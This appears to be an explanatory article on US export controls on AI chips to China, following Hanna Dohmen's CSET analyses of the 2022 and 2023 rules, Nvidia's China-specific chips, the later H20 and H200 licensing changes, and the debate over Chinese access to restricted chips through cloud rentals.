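# Hanna Dohmen's analyses of US export controls on AI chips to China

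## Hanna Dohmen and the October 2022 chip controls

Hanna Dohmen is a researcher at Georgetown University in Washington who studies US export controls on semiconductors, especially those that limit China's access to the chips companies use to train artificial intelligence. Export controls require a government licence to send certain goods, software or technology to certain countries or buyers, or for certain uses. In October 2022 the United States placed such controls on the most powerful AI chips, and since 2023 Dohmen and her co-authors have published a series of analyses of the controls and China's responses.

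Dohmen works at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, which lists her as a senior research analyst. The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, also lists her as a nonresident fellow of its Global China Hub. She previously advised multinational companies on geopolitical, regulatory and reputational risks as a consultant. By February 2025 she was studying for a law degree at Georgetown, according to *Hanna Dohmen* (2025), a short biography that accompanied her testimony to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a congressional advisory body. Some of her most detailed readings of the export regulations date from 2023, before she began law school.

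Dohmen did nearly all of this work jointly with others. In May and June 2023, CSET published the two parts of *Controlling Access to Advanced Compute via the Cloud*, in which researchers from CSET and the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), another Washington think tank, examined whether export law could stop Chinese customers from renting chips they could not buy. That December, CSET published *A Bigger Yard, A Higher Fence*, a guide to the first large revision of the chip rules, for which its researchers checked more than 100 chips against the new criteria. In January 2024, CSET (2024) sent the government a formal comment on cloud computing, listing as contacts Dohmen and her frequent co-author Jacob Feldgoise, a data research analyst at CSET. A 2024 CSET data snapshot covered the AI chips of the Chinese company Huawei. In July 2024, Dohmen, Feldgoise and the political scientist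 Charles Kupchan discussed the wider policy in *The Limits of the China Chip Ban*, an essay in the magazine Foreign Affairs. Dohmen and Owen J. Daniels published *China's Overlooked AI Strategy* in the same magazine a year later. CSET describes it as a study of China's release of advanced open AI models.

### Why chips, and by what law

Developers build an AI model from data, algorithms and computing power. People can copy data and algorithms and send them across a border in seconds, but computing power depends on chips, which have to be physically shipped. Only a handful of companies can design or manufacture the most advanced chips. Nvidia, a Californian company, designs the ones that most AI developers use, and contract manufacturers such as TSMC in Taiwan produce them with American software and machinery. The US government can therefore restrict the supply of chips in a way that it cannot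 restrict data or algorithms.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, exercises this hold. It writes and enforces the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which include a long list of controlled items, each with its own classification number. A company must apply to BIS for a licence to ship a listed item to a restricted destination, and BIS publishes in advance how it will judge applications. Under a "presumption of denial", an applicant should expect a refusal.

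Other controls in the EAR depend on who the buyer is. The Entity List names organisations that the government has reasonable cause to regard as a risk to US national security or foreign policy. Officials from several departments can add an organisation by majority vote but must agree unanimously to remove one. Exporters need a licence to sell to a listed organisation, even for goods that other Chinese firms may buy freely, and BIS usually refuses it. Huawei has been on the list since 2019.

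Most advanced chips are made in Asia, so both kinds of control would miss a great deal if they covered only goods made in America. BIS therefore uses foreign direct product rules, which extend US controls to goods made abroad with US technology, software or equipment. Under these rules, a chip that a Taiwanese factory makes for a Chinese customer can need an American licence, even though neither company is American and the chip never enters the United States.

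### The rule of October 7, 2022

The Bureau of Industry and Security (2022) issued the chip controls in an interim final rule, which takes effect without waiting for public comment. Parts of the rule took effect on October 7 and the chip controls on October 21.

BIS gave mainly military reasons for the controls. It wrote that China was using advanced computing to speed up military decisions, planning and logistics, to run autonomous systems for tasks such as radar and jamming, and to improve the calculations behind nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles. BIS also raised a human rights concern about the use of AI to monitor and track citizens.

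The chip controls nevertheless applied to civilian buyers in China as well as military ones. China's policy of military-civil fusion aims to remove the barriers between civilian research and the defence industry. In explaining its controls on chipmaking, BIS argued that this policy makes it harder for a supplier to tell which goods will end up in a weapons programme. The CSET and CNAS researchers applied the same reasoning to the chips themselves. They argued that if any advanced technology in China may reach the military, a control that covers only declared military buyers will still let some chips through to it.

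BIS created a new classification, 3A090, to identify the chips. It covered only chips that met two thresholds, one for processing power and one for the speed of connections to other chips.

The performance threshold needs some explanation, because chips work on numbers of different lengths, measured in bits. Shorter numbers are less precise but quicker to handle, so a chip typically completes more 8-bit operations in a second than 16-bit ones. BIS put the different rates on one scale by multiplying each by the bit length:

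score = trillions of operations per second × bit length of the operation

If a chip has different scores at different bit lengths, the highest one counts. BIS set the threshold at 4,800 and gave two examples of chips that would just reach it, one performing 600 trillion operations a second on 8-bit integers and one performing 300 trillion a second on 16-bit floating-point numbers. In its 2023 revision, BIS named this measure total processing performance (TPP). CSET's guide to that revision describes the new definition as "extremely similar" to the old one, with more detail to help companies comply.

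Technical notes to the rule explain how to calculate a chip's performance. The rate is the theoretical maximum, with every part of the chip working at once, and BIS takes the highest figure that the manufacturer claims in a manual or brochure. An outsider with a datasheet can therefore work out whether a chip reaches the threshold, which is roughly what CSET's researchers later did for their list of more than 100. Manufacturers often print two figures, because some chips can skip zeros in the data they process ("sparsity"), which doubles the advertised speed. Only the lower figure, for dense data processed without this shortcut, counts. A manufacturer also can't avoid the controls by spreading the work over several weaker chips on one circuit board, since the controls have applied to the board's combined performance from the start, according to CSET's guide.

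The interconnect threshold was 600 gigabytes per second, counting all data passing into and out of a chip except traffic with its working memory. This speed matters because developers train large models on hundreds or thousands of chips that must keep exchanging intermediate results, and slow links leave expensive processors idle. BIS also counted any speed that a chip was "programmable to have", so a manufacturer could not bring a fast chip under the threshold with a software limit that the buyer could remove.

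The new chip control applied mainly to China, which in CSET's guide includes Macau. Exporters needed a licence to send a 3A090 chip there or to move one within the country, and BIS reviewed most applications under a presumption of denial. BIS expected its controls on chips and the computers containing them to add about 1,600 licence applications a year. Chips already in China stayed in use, and a licence exception let suppliers keep repairing them and updating their software if the original export had been lawful. The chip control depended on where the chip was delivered, regardless of who owned the buyer, and it did not cover the sale of computing power as a cloud service.

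BIS reinforced these controls with new foreign direct product rules. One covered advanced chips, and computers containing them, made anywhere in the world with specified US technology, if the supplier knew they were going to China. Another covered a wider range of goods for supercomputers in China. BIS defined a supercomputer as a system that can perform at least 100 quadrillion 64-bit calculations a second, or 200 quadrillion 32-bit ones, within 41,600 cubic feet. BIS also required licences for many more foreign-made goods going to 28 Chinese organisations already on the Entity List. These included the AI companies SenseTime, Megvii and iFlytek, and the National University of Defense Technology, whose Tianhe supercomputers the US government believes have been used for work on nuclear explosives.

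The rule also applied to Chinese chip designers. A company headquartered in China needed a US licence to send the design of a 3A090 chip abroad for manufacture if it had used certain American software to create the design. Most design firms own no factory, so this blocked the obvious alternative to Nvidia's chips, which was Chinese designs made in Taiwan.

To keep China from making such chips at home, BIS required licences for certain advanced chipmaking equipment and for other goods going to Chinese factories that produce advanced chips. It also added a US persons control, which governs what US citizens, residents and companies may do even when they ship no items subject to US export controls. For example, an American engineer would now need a licence to service foreign machinery in one of those factories.

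### The A100 and the A800

Nvidia's A100, then a standard chip for training AI models, shows how the thresholds worked. Nvidia's datasheet lists a 16-bit speed of 312 trillion operations a second without sparsity, which gives a score of 312 × 16 = 4,992, above the threshold of 4,800. The 8-bit speed of 624 trillion gives the same score (624 × 8). NVLink, Nvidia's high-speed link between chips, runs at 600 gigabytes per second on the A100, exactly the figure in the rule. The A100 therefore met both thresholds and needed a licence. It met them so narrowly that BIS probably chose the numbers with this chip in mind.

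Fortune (2023) reported that Nvidia had warned in August 2022 that about $400 million in quarterly sales was at risk. By early November it was offering Chinese customers a substitute chip, the A800. In a Reuters report carried by Euronews (2022), an Nvidia spokesperson said the A800 met the government's test and "cannot be programmed to exceed it", apparently referring to the rule's wording. The chip had gone into production in the third quarter, so Nvidia was making it before BIS published the rule or within weeks afterward. At least two large Chinese server makers were already advertising products with it.

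The specifications in Lenovo Press' *ThinkSystem NVIDIA A800 PCIe 4.0 GPUs*, a server maker's product guide, show how little Nvidia had changed.

| | A100 | A800 |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit operations per second, dense | 312 trillion | 312 trillion |
| Performance score (threshold 4,800) | 4,992 | 4,992 |
| NVLink speed (threshold 600 GB/s) | 600 GB/s | 400 GB/s |
| Licence needed for China under 3A090 in 2022 | Yes | No |

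The rule counted all of a chip's connections, including the ordinary link between the chip and the rest of the computer, which carries 64 gigabytes per second on the A100. With the same link, the A800 reaches 464 gigabytes per second, still well below 600. Nvidia's datasheet for the workstation version of the A800 also lists an NVLink speed of 400 gigabytes per second.

The control applied only to chips that reached both thresholds, so Nvidia needed to get below only one. It could have cut the A100's calculating speed by about 4 per cent, but instead it slowed the links by a third and left the calculating speed unchanged. It took the same approach with the newer and much faster H100, whose Chinese version it called the H800. A small cut in calculating speed would not have exempted the H100, whose score was more than three times the threshold.

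BIS came to think that the slower links hindered Chinese developers very little. CSET's guide quotes its view that chips of this kind could "provide nearly comparable AI model training capability". In a prominent later case, DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained its R1 reasoning model on H800 chips, which the United States did not restrict before October 2023, according to the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS, 2025), another Washington think tank. R1 is good evidence that a capable team could train a strong model on the permitted chips, but weaker evidence that the slower links did no harm, since nobody knows what the same team would have built with H100s.

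BIS dropped the interconnect threshold in October 2023. According to CNAS (2025), the United States strengthened its chip controls again in 2024 and 2025.

Nvidia had broken no law. It had compared its products with two thresholds in a public regulation and changed a chip to fall below one of them. Dohmen and her colleagues make similar comparisons to work out which chips and buyers a rule covers, and what a Chinese company can still lawfully buy or rent. It is harder to establish whether the controls serve their purpose. BIS wrote them to hold back China's armed forces, and a chip shortage at a Chinese internet company is at best indirect evidence that they do so. In its December 2023 guide, CSET expected the controls to push Chinese firms towards stockpiles, weaker chips and domestic suppliers, but left open whether this would slow China's work on advanced weapons.

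## The October 2023 update: which chips and which buyers are covered

On October 17, 2023, BIS announced its first large revision of the chip controls. In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), it dropped the threshold for interconnect speed and added two tests. It also extended the controls to dozens more countries and, for the first time, made some licences depend on where the buyer is headquartered. One commenter had complained that only a small group of specialists could fully understand the 2022 rule. BIS disagreed but rewrote parts of the text for clarity.

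Dohmen and Feldgoise classified more than 100 chips under the new rule for CSET's December 2023 guide, but they warned exporters not to use their table as a compliance tool. One of the new tests requires the size of the silicon, which manufacturers do not always publish, and Dohmen and Feldgoise could not find it for some chips.

### The new tests

Removing the interconnect threshold brought chips like the A800 under the controls. But a Chinese company could still train a large model by buying more of a weaker chip, one below the limit of 4,800 for total processing performance (TPP). Dohmen and Feldgoise think officials probably wanted to lower the limit to 1,600 for this reason. On its own, that limit would also have covered gaming chips and discontinued data-centre chips, which the government did not want to control, so BIS needed a way to identify modern data-centre chips.

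It used performance density (PD) to identify the modern ones:

PD = TPP ÷ area of the chip's advanced logic dies in square millimetres

A die is the piece of silicon that carries the circuit. Newer designs and manufacturing processes fit more computing power into each square millimetre, which usually saves energy and lowers the cost of training. Only dies made with advanced processes, typically 16 nanometres or below, count towards the area, so a manufacturer can't lower a chip's density by adding cheap silicon made with older processes. The area includes on-chip caches but excludes separate stacks of memory.

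BIS wrote that the density test would stop buyers from replacing restricted chips with a larger number of smaller ones. The A100, for example, has a TPP of 4,992 and a die of 826 square millimetres, which gives a density of 6.04. If a designer split it into three equal chips, each would have a TPP of only 1,664 but the same density, which is above the limit of 5.92, so each would need a licence. Quarters would not be covered, because their TPP of 1,248 is below the floor of 1,600.

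The other new test is whether the manufacturer designed or marketed the chip for data centres. BIS and company lawyers check the chip for features such as a high-bandwidth connection socket, and read the manufacturer's datasheets and press releases. Together the tests sort chips into three groups.

| | Regular licence | Notified Advanced Computing | Not controlled under 3A090 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data-centre chip | TPP of 4,800 or more; or TPP of 1,600 or more with PD of 5.92 or more | TPP from 2,400 to below 4,800 with PD from 1.6 to below 5.92; or TPP of 1,600 or more with PD from 3.2 to below 5.92 | Any other |
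| Other chip | Never | TPP of 4,800 or more | TPP below 4,800 |

Notified Advanced Computing (NAC) is formally an exception to the licence requirement. An exporter with a written purchase order from a Chinese customer notifies BIS at least 25 days before the first shipment, and BIS and other agencies review the notice. If they raise no objection, the exporter may ship. The exception does not cover military buyers or uses. Because the agencies can refuse, and the standard they would apply was unknown in 2023, CSET's guide treats NAC as an expedited licence.

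### The A800, the RTX 4090 and the H20

The A800 has the same TPP and density as the A100, so it now exceeded both limits. *All In*, a note on the new rules by the research firm Rhodium Group, points out that BIS set the density limit just below the A100's figure. A small cut in calculating speed would have freed an A100 from the 2022 rule, but under the new rules the same cut would only have moved it from a regular licence to NAC. A chip of that size would have had to lose just over half its speed to avoid both.

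The RTX 4090 is a graphics card for video games, and Nvidia (2023) listed it among the affected products in a filing on the day of the announcement. BIS controls a chip outside the data-centre category only if its TPP is at least 4,800, so by BIS's measure the card is roughly as fast as an A100, or faster. Dohmen and Feldgoise nevertheless placed it under NAC. The card's category soon mattered, because on October 23 the government told Nvidia to apply the licence requirement at once to data-centre products with a TPP of 4,800 or more, according to Tom's Hardware's *US Govt Speeds Up Export Restrictions for Nvidia's GPUs*. Nvidia named the A100, A800, H100, H800 and L40S as affected, but not the RTX 4090.

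Rhodium Group read the new rules as a "don't even bother" signal to chip designers thinking of developing a high-performance chip for China, because the rules would catch up. But on November 9, about three weeks after the announcement, Patel, Nishball and Xie (2023) reported in *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions* that Nvidia already had samples of three new chips for China. The most important was the H20, a cut-down H100.

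*The H20 Problem*, a paper by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, gives the H20's speed as 296 trillion 8-bit or 148 trillion 16-bit operations a second. Both figures give a TPP of 2,368 (296 × 8, or 148 × 16). TweakTown's *NVIDIA's tweaked H20 AI GPU enters mass production in Q2 2024* (2024) puts the chip's density at 2.9. Its TPP is 32 points below the 2,400 at which NAC would apply to a chip of that density. It is well above 1,600, but there NAC applies only from a density of 3.2. This is an application of the rule to published figures, not an official classification, but it is consistent with Nvidia selling the chip in China without a licence for more than a year.

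| | TPP | PD | Data-centre chip | Treatment for China, late 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A800 | 4,992 | 6.04 | Yes | Regular licence, presumption of denial |
| RTX 4090 | At least 4,800 | Not relevant | No | NAC |
| H20 | 2,368 | About 2.9 | Yes | Not controlled under 3A090 |

Classifying chips this way shows which ones a rule covers, but it is a poor guide to how much a Chinese developer loses. The H20 is the best example. Measured by TPP, it has about 15 per cent of the H100's performance, yet the Institute for Progress, citing Patel and colleagues, put it 20 per cent ahead of the H100 at inference, the running of a finished model. Inference depends heavily on how fast a chip can read from its memory, and BIS had set no limit on that. The effect on Chinese military AI is even harder to infer from a chip's score, and no list of chips could have settled it. Dohmen and Feldgoise called it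 "an open question".

### Buyers outside China

BIS also extended the chip control to 43 more countries, mostly in the Middle East, Africa and Central Asia, because it feared that buyers there would pass chips on to China. It was particularly concerned about countries with commercial and research ties to Chinese AI. According to CSET's data, Chinese researchers write AI papers with colleagues in Pakistan, Saudi Arabia and Vietnam more often than with colleagues in any of the other 40 countries.

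BIS introduced a headquarters-based control because it had seen credible reports of Chinese firms using foreign subsidiaries to buy controlled chips and run data centres abroad. An exporter now needs a licence for any destination if it knows that the buyer, an intermediary or the final user has its headquarters, or its ultimate parent's headquarters, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The control applies, for example, to a Chinese company buying chips for a data centre in Germany, which a licence requirement for Saudi Arabia does little to prevent. Dohmen and Feldgoise noted that BIS had never before used a customer's headquarters in this way to prevent circumvention.

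According to Dohmen's analysis, BIS would probably deny a licence to ship an H100 to China or to an Alibaba subsidiary in Saudi Arabia, but approve one for a Saudi subsidiary of OVHcloud, a French company. It would probably decide case by case for a Tencent subsidiary in Germany. So the owner's nationality decides the outcome in Saudi Arabia, but location still makes some difference for Chinese-owned buyers.

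Most of these restrictions did not apply to the lighter group of chips. An exporter could send an RTX 4090 to a Baidu subsidiary in Vietnam, or to a ByteDance subsidiary in Britain, without a licence or a notice. Chinese companies could also still rent restricted chips from foreign cloud providers, a gap that Dohmen and Feldgoise expected BIS to address next.

### Chip designs and factories

Since 2022, BIS had controlled Chinese chip designs sent abroad for manufacture. The October 2023 update extended this control to designs from firms headquartered in any country under a US arms embargo, and required a further licence to pass the design files on from certain other countries. BIS also added two leading Chinese AI chip designers, Biren and Moore Threads, to the Entity List.

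Foundries, which manufacture chips to other companies' designs, find the control hard to apply because they have no tool for calculating TPP and density from a design file. They mostly rely on what the customer tells them, and if the customer has lied or has not applied for a licence, the foundry may become part of the violation. BIS gave foundries a simpler warning sign, which is that the design will go into a product with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory (fast memory stacked beside the processor). The foundry then has a duty to investigate further, and can question the customer or examine the design in more detail.

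Dohmen and Feldgoise judged that the warning sign had probably made evasion significantly harder. Their judgment was optimistic. In January 2025, while a case was open over TSMC dies that had reached Huawei through shell companies, BIS issued a rule (Federal Register, 2025) that gave foundries what the agency called "bright-line rules" for vetting customers.

### Processors that BIS probably did not mean to control

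In August 2024, Feldgoise and Dohmen revisited the classifications in CSET's *A Growing Yard*, using a larger set of more than 900 products. They examined general-purpose processors (CPUs), which run ordinary software and coordinate the specialised chips in an AI server. Designers had begun adding circuits to CPUs for multiplying matrices, the main operation in AI, and some CPUs had become fast enough to reach the thresholds. Three of Tachyum's Prodigy processors and Tesla's D1 chip appeared to need a full licence for China. Thirteen of Intel's Xeon data-centre processors appeared to fall under NAC.

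The two researchers doubted that BIS had intended 3A090 to cover CPUs. When BIS named the types of chip it meant to control under 3A090, it left out CPUs, though it named them in a separate anti-terrorism control that it updated at the same time. But a chip's type does not exempt it if its performance is high enough.

CPU makers seldom publish the speed figure that TPP requires. Feldgoise and Dohmen usually had to calculate it:

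trillions of operations per second = operations per core per cycle × number of cores × clock speed in gigahertz ÷ 1,000

Calculating TPP requires choosing a clock speed, because a processor has a base speed and a higher "boost" speed. An imaginary processor with 60 cores, each completing 2,000 8-bit operations per cycle, would have a TPP of 1,920 at a base speed of 2 gigahertz and 2,880 at a boost speed of 3 gigahertz. If its area were 1,200 square millimetres, it would be uncontrolled at the base speed but fall under NAC at the boost speed. Feldgoise and Dohmen used the boost speed for all cores where they could find it, and asked BIS to set a standard. They also asked for a different warning sign for foundries, since very few CPUs use high-bandwidth memory.

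Dohmen and her co-author did not recommend for or against exempting CPUs. An exemption would give China more chips for running AI models, which would free its scarce AI chips for training new ones. Without an exemption, they expected Intel and AMD to disable the matrix circuits and keep selling their CPUs, and nervous Chinese customers to turn to domestic processors. Intel had earned 27 per cent of its 2023 revenue in China. According to a disclosure with the analysis, both researchers also consulted on semiconductor policy for the law firm Covington & Burling. BIS had not clarified its position when Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Should Clarify Whether Chip Controls Apply to AI-Capable CPUs* (2024) covered their work that month.

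### New treatment for the H20 and H200

The H20 remained outside the thresholds, but the 2022 rule also bars chips well below the 3A090 limits from use in a Chinese supercomputer, and about 2,700 H20s together reach the performance in BIS's definition of one. In April 2025 the Institute for Progress argued that Chinese companies were very likely to break this rule. They had reportedly ordered $16 billion worth of H20s, about 1.3 million chips, and would have had to spread them over some 500 separate clusters to comply. The evidence was circumstantial, but on April 9 the government told Nvidia that the H20 now needed a licence for China, as did any chip matching its memory bandwidth, its interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two. Nvidia (2025) disclosed that officials had cited the risk of use in a supercomputer. The government thus brought back interconnect bandwidth, a criterion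 BIS had dropped in 2023, through a notice to one company rather than a change to the published thresholds.

Nvidia (2025) took a $4.5 billion charge on unsold H20s and purchase commitments. Fortune (2025) reported that by late July the Trump administration had changed course and signalled that it might allow sales.

In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for exports to China and Macau of chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. BIS named Nvidia's H200 as an example. Nvidia lists the H200's 16-bit speed as 1,979 trillion operations per second with sparsity. Halving that to remove the effect of sparsity, then multiplying by 16, gives a TPP of about 15,800, which is more than three times the level at which a licence becomes compulsory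 and nearly seven times the H20's TPP.

The 2023 thresholds still determine which chips need a licence, but BIS changed how it judges applications and attached conditions. The chip must already be on sale in the United States, and an independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment. For each chip model, the total computing power sent to China may not exceed half of what the supplier has shipped to American customers. The applicant must also show that exports will not delay American orders, and that the buyer screens anyone who uses the chips remotely.

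BIS kept the presumption of denial for Chinese-owned buyers outside China. On paper, this reversed the order in CSET's 2023 examples. Tencent could now have an application for H200s in Shenzhen judged on its merits, while an application from its German subsidiary would probably be refused. But James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reported in August that ByteDance and Tencent had to keep most of their US-licensed allowances, understood to be up to 100,000 chips each, outside the mainland.

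By then, the status of the headquarters-based control had become uncertain. In January 2025, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which required a licence to send the most restricted chips almost anywhere in the world. BIS moved the headquarters requirement for those chips into this worldwide one. Four months later, under President Trump, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce its new requirements, and exporters began to ask whether the older headquarters requirement still applied. On May 31, 2026, BIS confirmed in *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* that exporters still need a licence to sell these chips to a Chinese-owned company in any country. It added that legitimate data centres already using such chips could keep using them until further notice.

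Permission to export the H200 has not led to many sales. BIS approved licences for more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for China between December 2025 and May 2026, but congressional records mark them "Approved, not shipped", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). China has also restricted imports, and let in the first H200s only in August. Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion of licensed H200-family chips there in the quarter that ended on October 25. On November 17 its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said without giving a reason that it was no longer shipping them, according to *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Ya Libnan.

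## Chinese access to restricted chips through cloud computing

The chip controls of 2022 and 2023 did not stop Chinese companies from renting restricted chips abroad. A company could send its data to a foreign data centre and train a model there without owning the hardware. Under this arrangement, called infrastructure as a service (IaaS), the customer rents the machines and decides what to run on them. In their posts of May and June 2023, the CSET and CNAS researchers advised against using export law to stop all Chinese customers from renting chips this way.

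### The legal problem in 2023

BIS has long treated providing computing capacity as a service. The EAR cover goods, software and technology, so in BIS's view a provider that only lets a customer run programs on its machines is not exporting anything. BIS took this position in a 2009 advisory opinion and reaffirmed it in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). If a rental involves an export, BIS regards the customer, not the provider, as the exporter.

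This ruled out most of BIS's usual tools, because the Entity List and the licence requirements for listed items and forbidden uses all depend on someone shipping something. The researchers at CSET and CNAS found only one part of the EAR that could apply to a cloud service, the US persons control. It covers American citizens, American companies and anyone located in the United States, but only if they know they are supporting a restricted activity. A separately established foreign subsidiary of an American company is not a US person, but its American employees are.

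The researchers considered two ways to use this control. A broad version would stop US persons from giving any user in China access to chips above the 3A090 thresholds. A targeted version would stop US persons from providing any cloud service, whether on advanced or ordinary chips, to China's military, security and intelligence services.

The researchers thought BIS "arguably" had the power to impose the broad version. Its authority for the targeted version was clearer, because in December 2022 Congress had let it regulate US persons' support for "foreign military, security, or intelligence services". BIS had not yet written that power into its regulations, which already required a licence for a much narrower set of activities, namely support for the intelligence arms of foreign militaries and for programmes to build weapons of mass destruction.

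One of CSET's hypothetical cases concerns a data centre in Indonesia owned by a French company, such as OVHcloud, that is not a US person. If no American takes part in selling the service, the United States has no control over the sale, even if the customer is the Chinese military's intelligence bureau. France could not apply a similar rule, because no other country has an equivalent of the US persons control. If an American does take part, the outcome depends on the customer.

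| Chinese customer | American knowingly involved in the sale | No American involved |
|---|---|---|
| Military intelligence, or a programme for weapons of mass destruction | Licence already required | No US control |
| Other military, security or intelligence services | BIS had the authority but had not used it | No US control |
| Any other user of restricted chips | BIS arguably had the authority but had not used it | No US control |

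Alibaba could lawfully buy restricted chips for a data centre in Virginia, since the chips would never leave the United States. The data centre would count as a US person because of its location, so BIS could in principle restrict its services to customers in China. But that would probably require a sales team based in the United States, or American staff who knew who was using the chips, and the researchers thought staff were unlikely to know this.

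American companies would bear most of the cost of a US persons control, because a foreign provider could escape it by taking Americans off its China sales team and an American provider could not. Allies would have to overhaul their export laws before they could adopt the same rule.

American providers also had no duty to find out where their customers were or which chips they used. If BIS had imposed a control in 2023, it could have held a provider liable only if it later discovered that the provider had knowingly served a forbidden customer. The researchers therefore expected any control to be ineffective without know-your-customer (KYC) rules. Even with such rules, a Chinese company might reach similar performance by renting or buying a larger number of weaker chips.

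They were more open to the targeted version but acknowledged that military-civil fusion makes it nearly impossible to be confident that a Chinese customer is purely commercial.

### CSET's advice to BIS in 2024

In the October 2023 update, BIS asked the public how to deal with IaaS. CSET replied as an organisation in January 2024 and advised against restricting American providers. It judged the number of Chinese organisations seeking restricted chips from them to be "likely minimal" while the gap between the chips available inside and outside China remained fairly small.

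CSET had found little public evidence that Chinese developers were training leading models abroad. It suggested that doing so might cost too much, or that China's own data rules might be deterring companies. Under the Data Security Law, a company needs a security review before it can send "important data" abroad, and Chinese ministries were still deciding what that term covered. Organisations doing military work would have further reason to avoid foreign providers, because using them could expose sensitive data. CSET also expected Chinese companies to feel safest using Chinese-owned data centres abroad, and BIS had just restricted chip sales to those centres through a control based on where a company is headquartered.

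CSET weighed this small benefit against three drawbacks. The first was that customers would move to foreign providers. Amazon, Microsoft and Google held about two-thirds of the world market, but Yotta, an Indian company, had already ordered 16,000 H100s and planned to order another 16,000. The second was that Chinese developers might turn to domestic chips, giving Chinese chip designers a larger market. The third was that the US government would lose a source of information about Chinese AI. But CSET also said that providers did not have to identify their customers, so this information was limited unless BIS also required providers to report it.

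In April 2024, Feldgoise and Dohmen (2024) responded under their own names to a BIS proposal that would require American IaaS providers to verify the identity of foreign customers and to report those who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks.

The two researchers supported the identity checks, under which providers would collect details such as a customer's address, payment method and IP address. They wanted BIS to delay the reporting requirement until allies had agreed to similar rules. Otherwise, they argued, foreign developers would have a reason to leave American providers, and allies might object to the US government learning about their companies' models. They also thought BIS had not explained why it wanted to monitor the training of models more than their use. Cybercriminals had recently used Llama 2, which anyone could download, so they had no need to train a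 model.

The proposed checks would not have applied to foreign providers or to the foreign subsidiaries of American ones. BIS could have used them to learn who was renting from Amazon in the United States, but not from OVHcloud in Indonesia.

A month before CSET's January comment, Heim and Egan (2023) had answered the same question from BIS in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*. Lennart Heim worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI, and Janet Egan was a student at the Harvard Kennedy School. They too opposed a blanket ban for similar reasons, but they were much more optimistic about controlling cloud services. A cloud provider already measures each customer's use for billing and can cut off access at any time, whereas a company that has exported a chip cannot see what the buyer does with it or take it back.

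Heim and Egan proposed identity checks for customers whose use exceeded 10²⁶ operations, the threshold for large training runs in a recent presidential order. Under their proposal, BIS would ban American providers from supplying that much computing power to organisations on the Entity List, and could extend the ban if a serious danger emerged. By their calculation, a developer would need at least 48,000 H100s, running at 40 per cent of their maximum speed, to reach that threshold in 60 days. Renting them would cost at least $350 million.

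They also wanted the government to collect figures every six months on how much computing power American providers rented to each region. CSET's advice depended on the size of the problem, but CSET had only scattered public evidence of this. The figures would have helped to measure it, at least for American providers.

### How much computing power Chinese companies rent

By 2026 there was much more evidence of renting. Tan (2026), in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, an article for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, described several cases, all of them legal. INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, had used about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100, through a data centre in Indonesia. Tencent had made a $1.2 billion deal with a Japanese provider for access to 15,000 B200s, also Blackwell chips. Alibaba and ByteDance had trained their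 latest language models on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia.

The total amount of computing power that Chinese companies rent is far less certain. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, wrote in its brief *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* that remote access could increase China's supply of advanced AI computing power by at least 60 per cent in 2026 if Chinese companies rent the equivalent of 670,000 H100s. IAPS did not estimate that number itself but cited a post from The Substrate, *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*

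The two figures imply that China had the equivalent of about 1.1 million H100s without the rentals (670,000 ÷ 0.6), so rented chips would make up more than a third of the combined total. INF Tech's and Tencent's chips total 17,300. Even if each were equivalent to three H100s, they would make up less than a tenth of the 670,000. The deals show that Chinese companies rent chips on a large scale, but they are not enough to confirm the estimate.

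None of this proves that CSET misjudged the situation in January 2024, because it had based its judgement on a small gap in chip performance and said that more Chinese companies might rent abroad if the gap widened. Its view that the headquarters-based control had dealt with the most worrying route looks weaker now. The control limited Chinese-owned data centres, but Tencent was willing to use a Japanese provider instead.

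The same deal supports CSET's objection to a control on American providers, because such a control would not have stopped Tencent from renting in Japan unless an American had taken part in the sale.

### The debate in Congress

Congress has tried to give BIS clear authority over cloud services. The House of Representatives passed a Remote Access Security Act in 2024, but the bill stalled in the Senate. Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced a new version in 2025, which the House has also passed. The new bill would extend export controls to remote access, so BIS could require a licence for the service itself.

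Supporters argue that it makes no sense to forbid selling a chip to a customer who can still use it over the internet. Opponents have repeated several points CSET made in 2024, including that the United States would lose intelligence and Chinese chipmakers would benefit. Tan also reported a tactical argument for waiting, which is that the United States can cut off cloud access only once and might do better to keep the threat in reserve. China could also retaliate, as it did in 2025 when it restricted rare earth exports after the United States extended its controls to more Chinese-owned subsidiaries.

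Some sceptics question how much individual renters gain. According to Tan, INF Tech's 2,300 chips were enough to adapt an existing frontier model but far too few to train a new one. Tan still concluded that the United States would eventually need some restriction on cloud access if it continued to limit China's access to frontier AI.

The Senate bill covers only IaaS. IAPS warned that a Chinese company could avoid it by training a model on a managed platform, where the provider also runs the underlying software, and recommended adding such platforms. The House bill appears to cover finished software services as well, which could give BIS power over foreign access to American AI models.

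### The rule of November 2026

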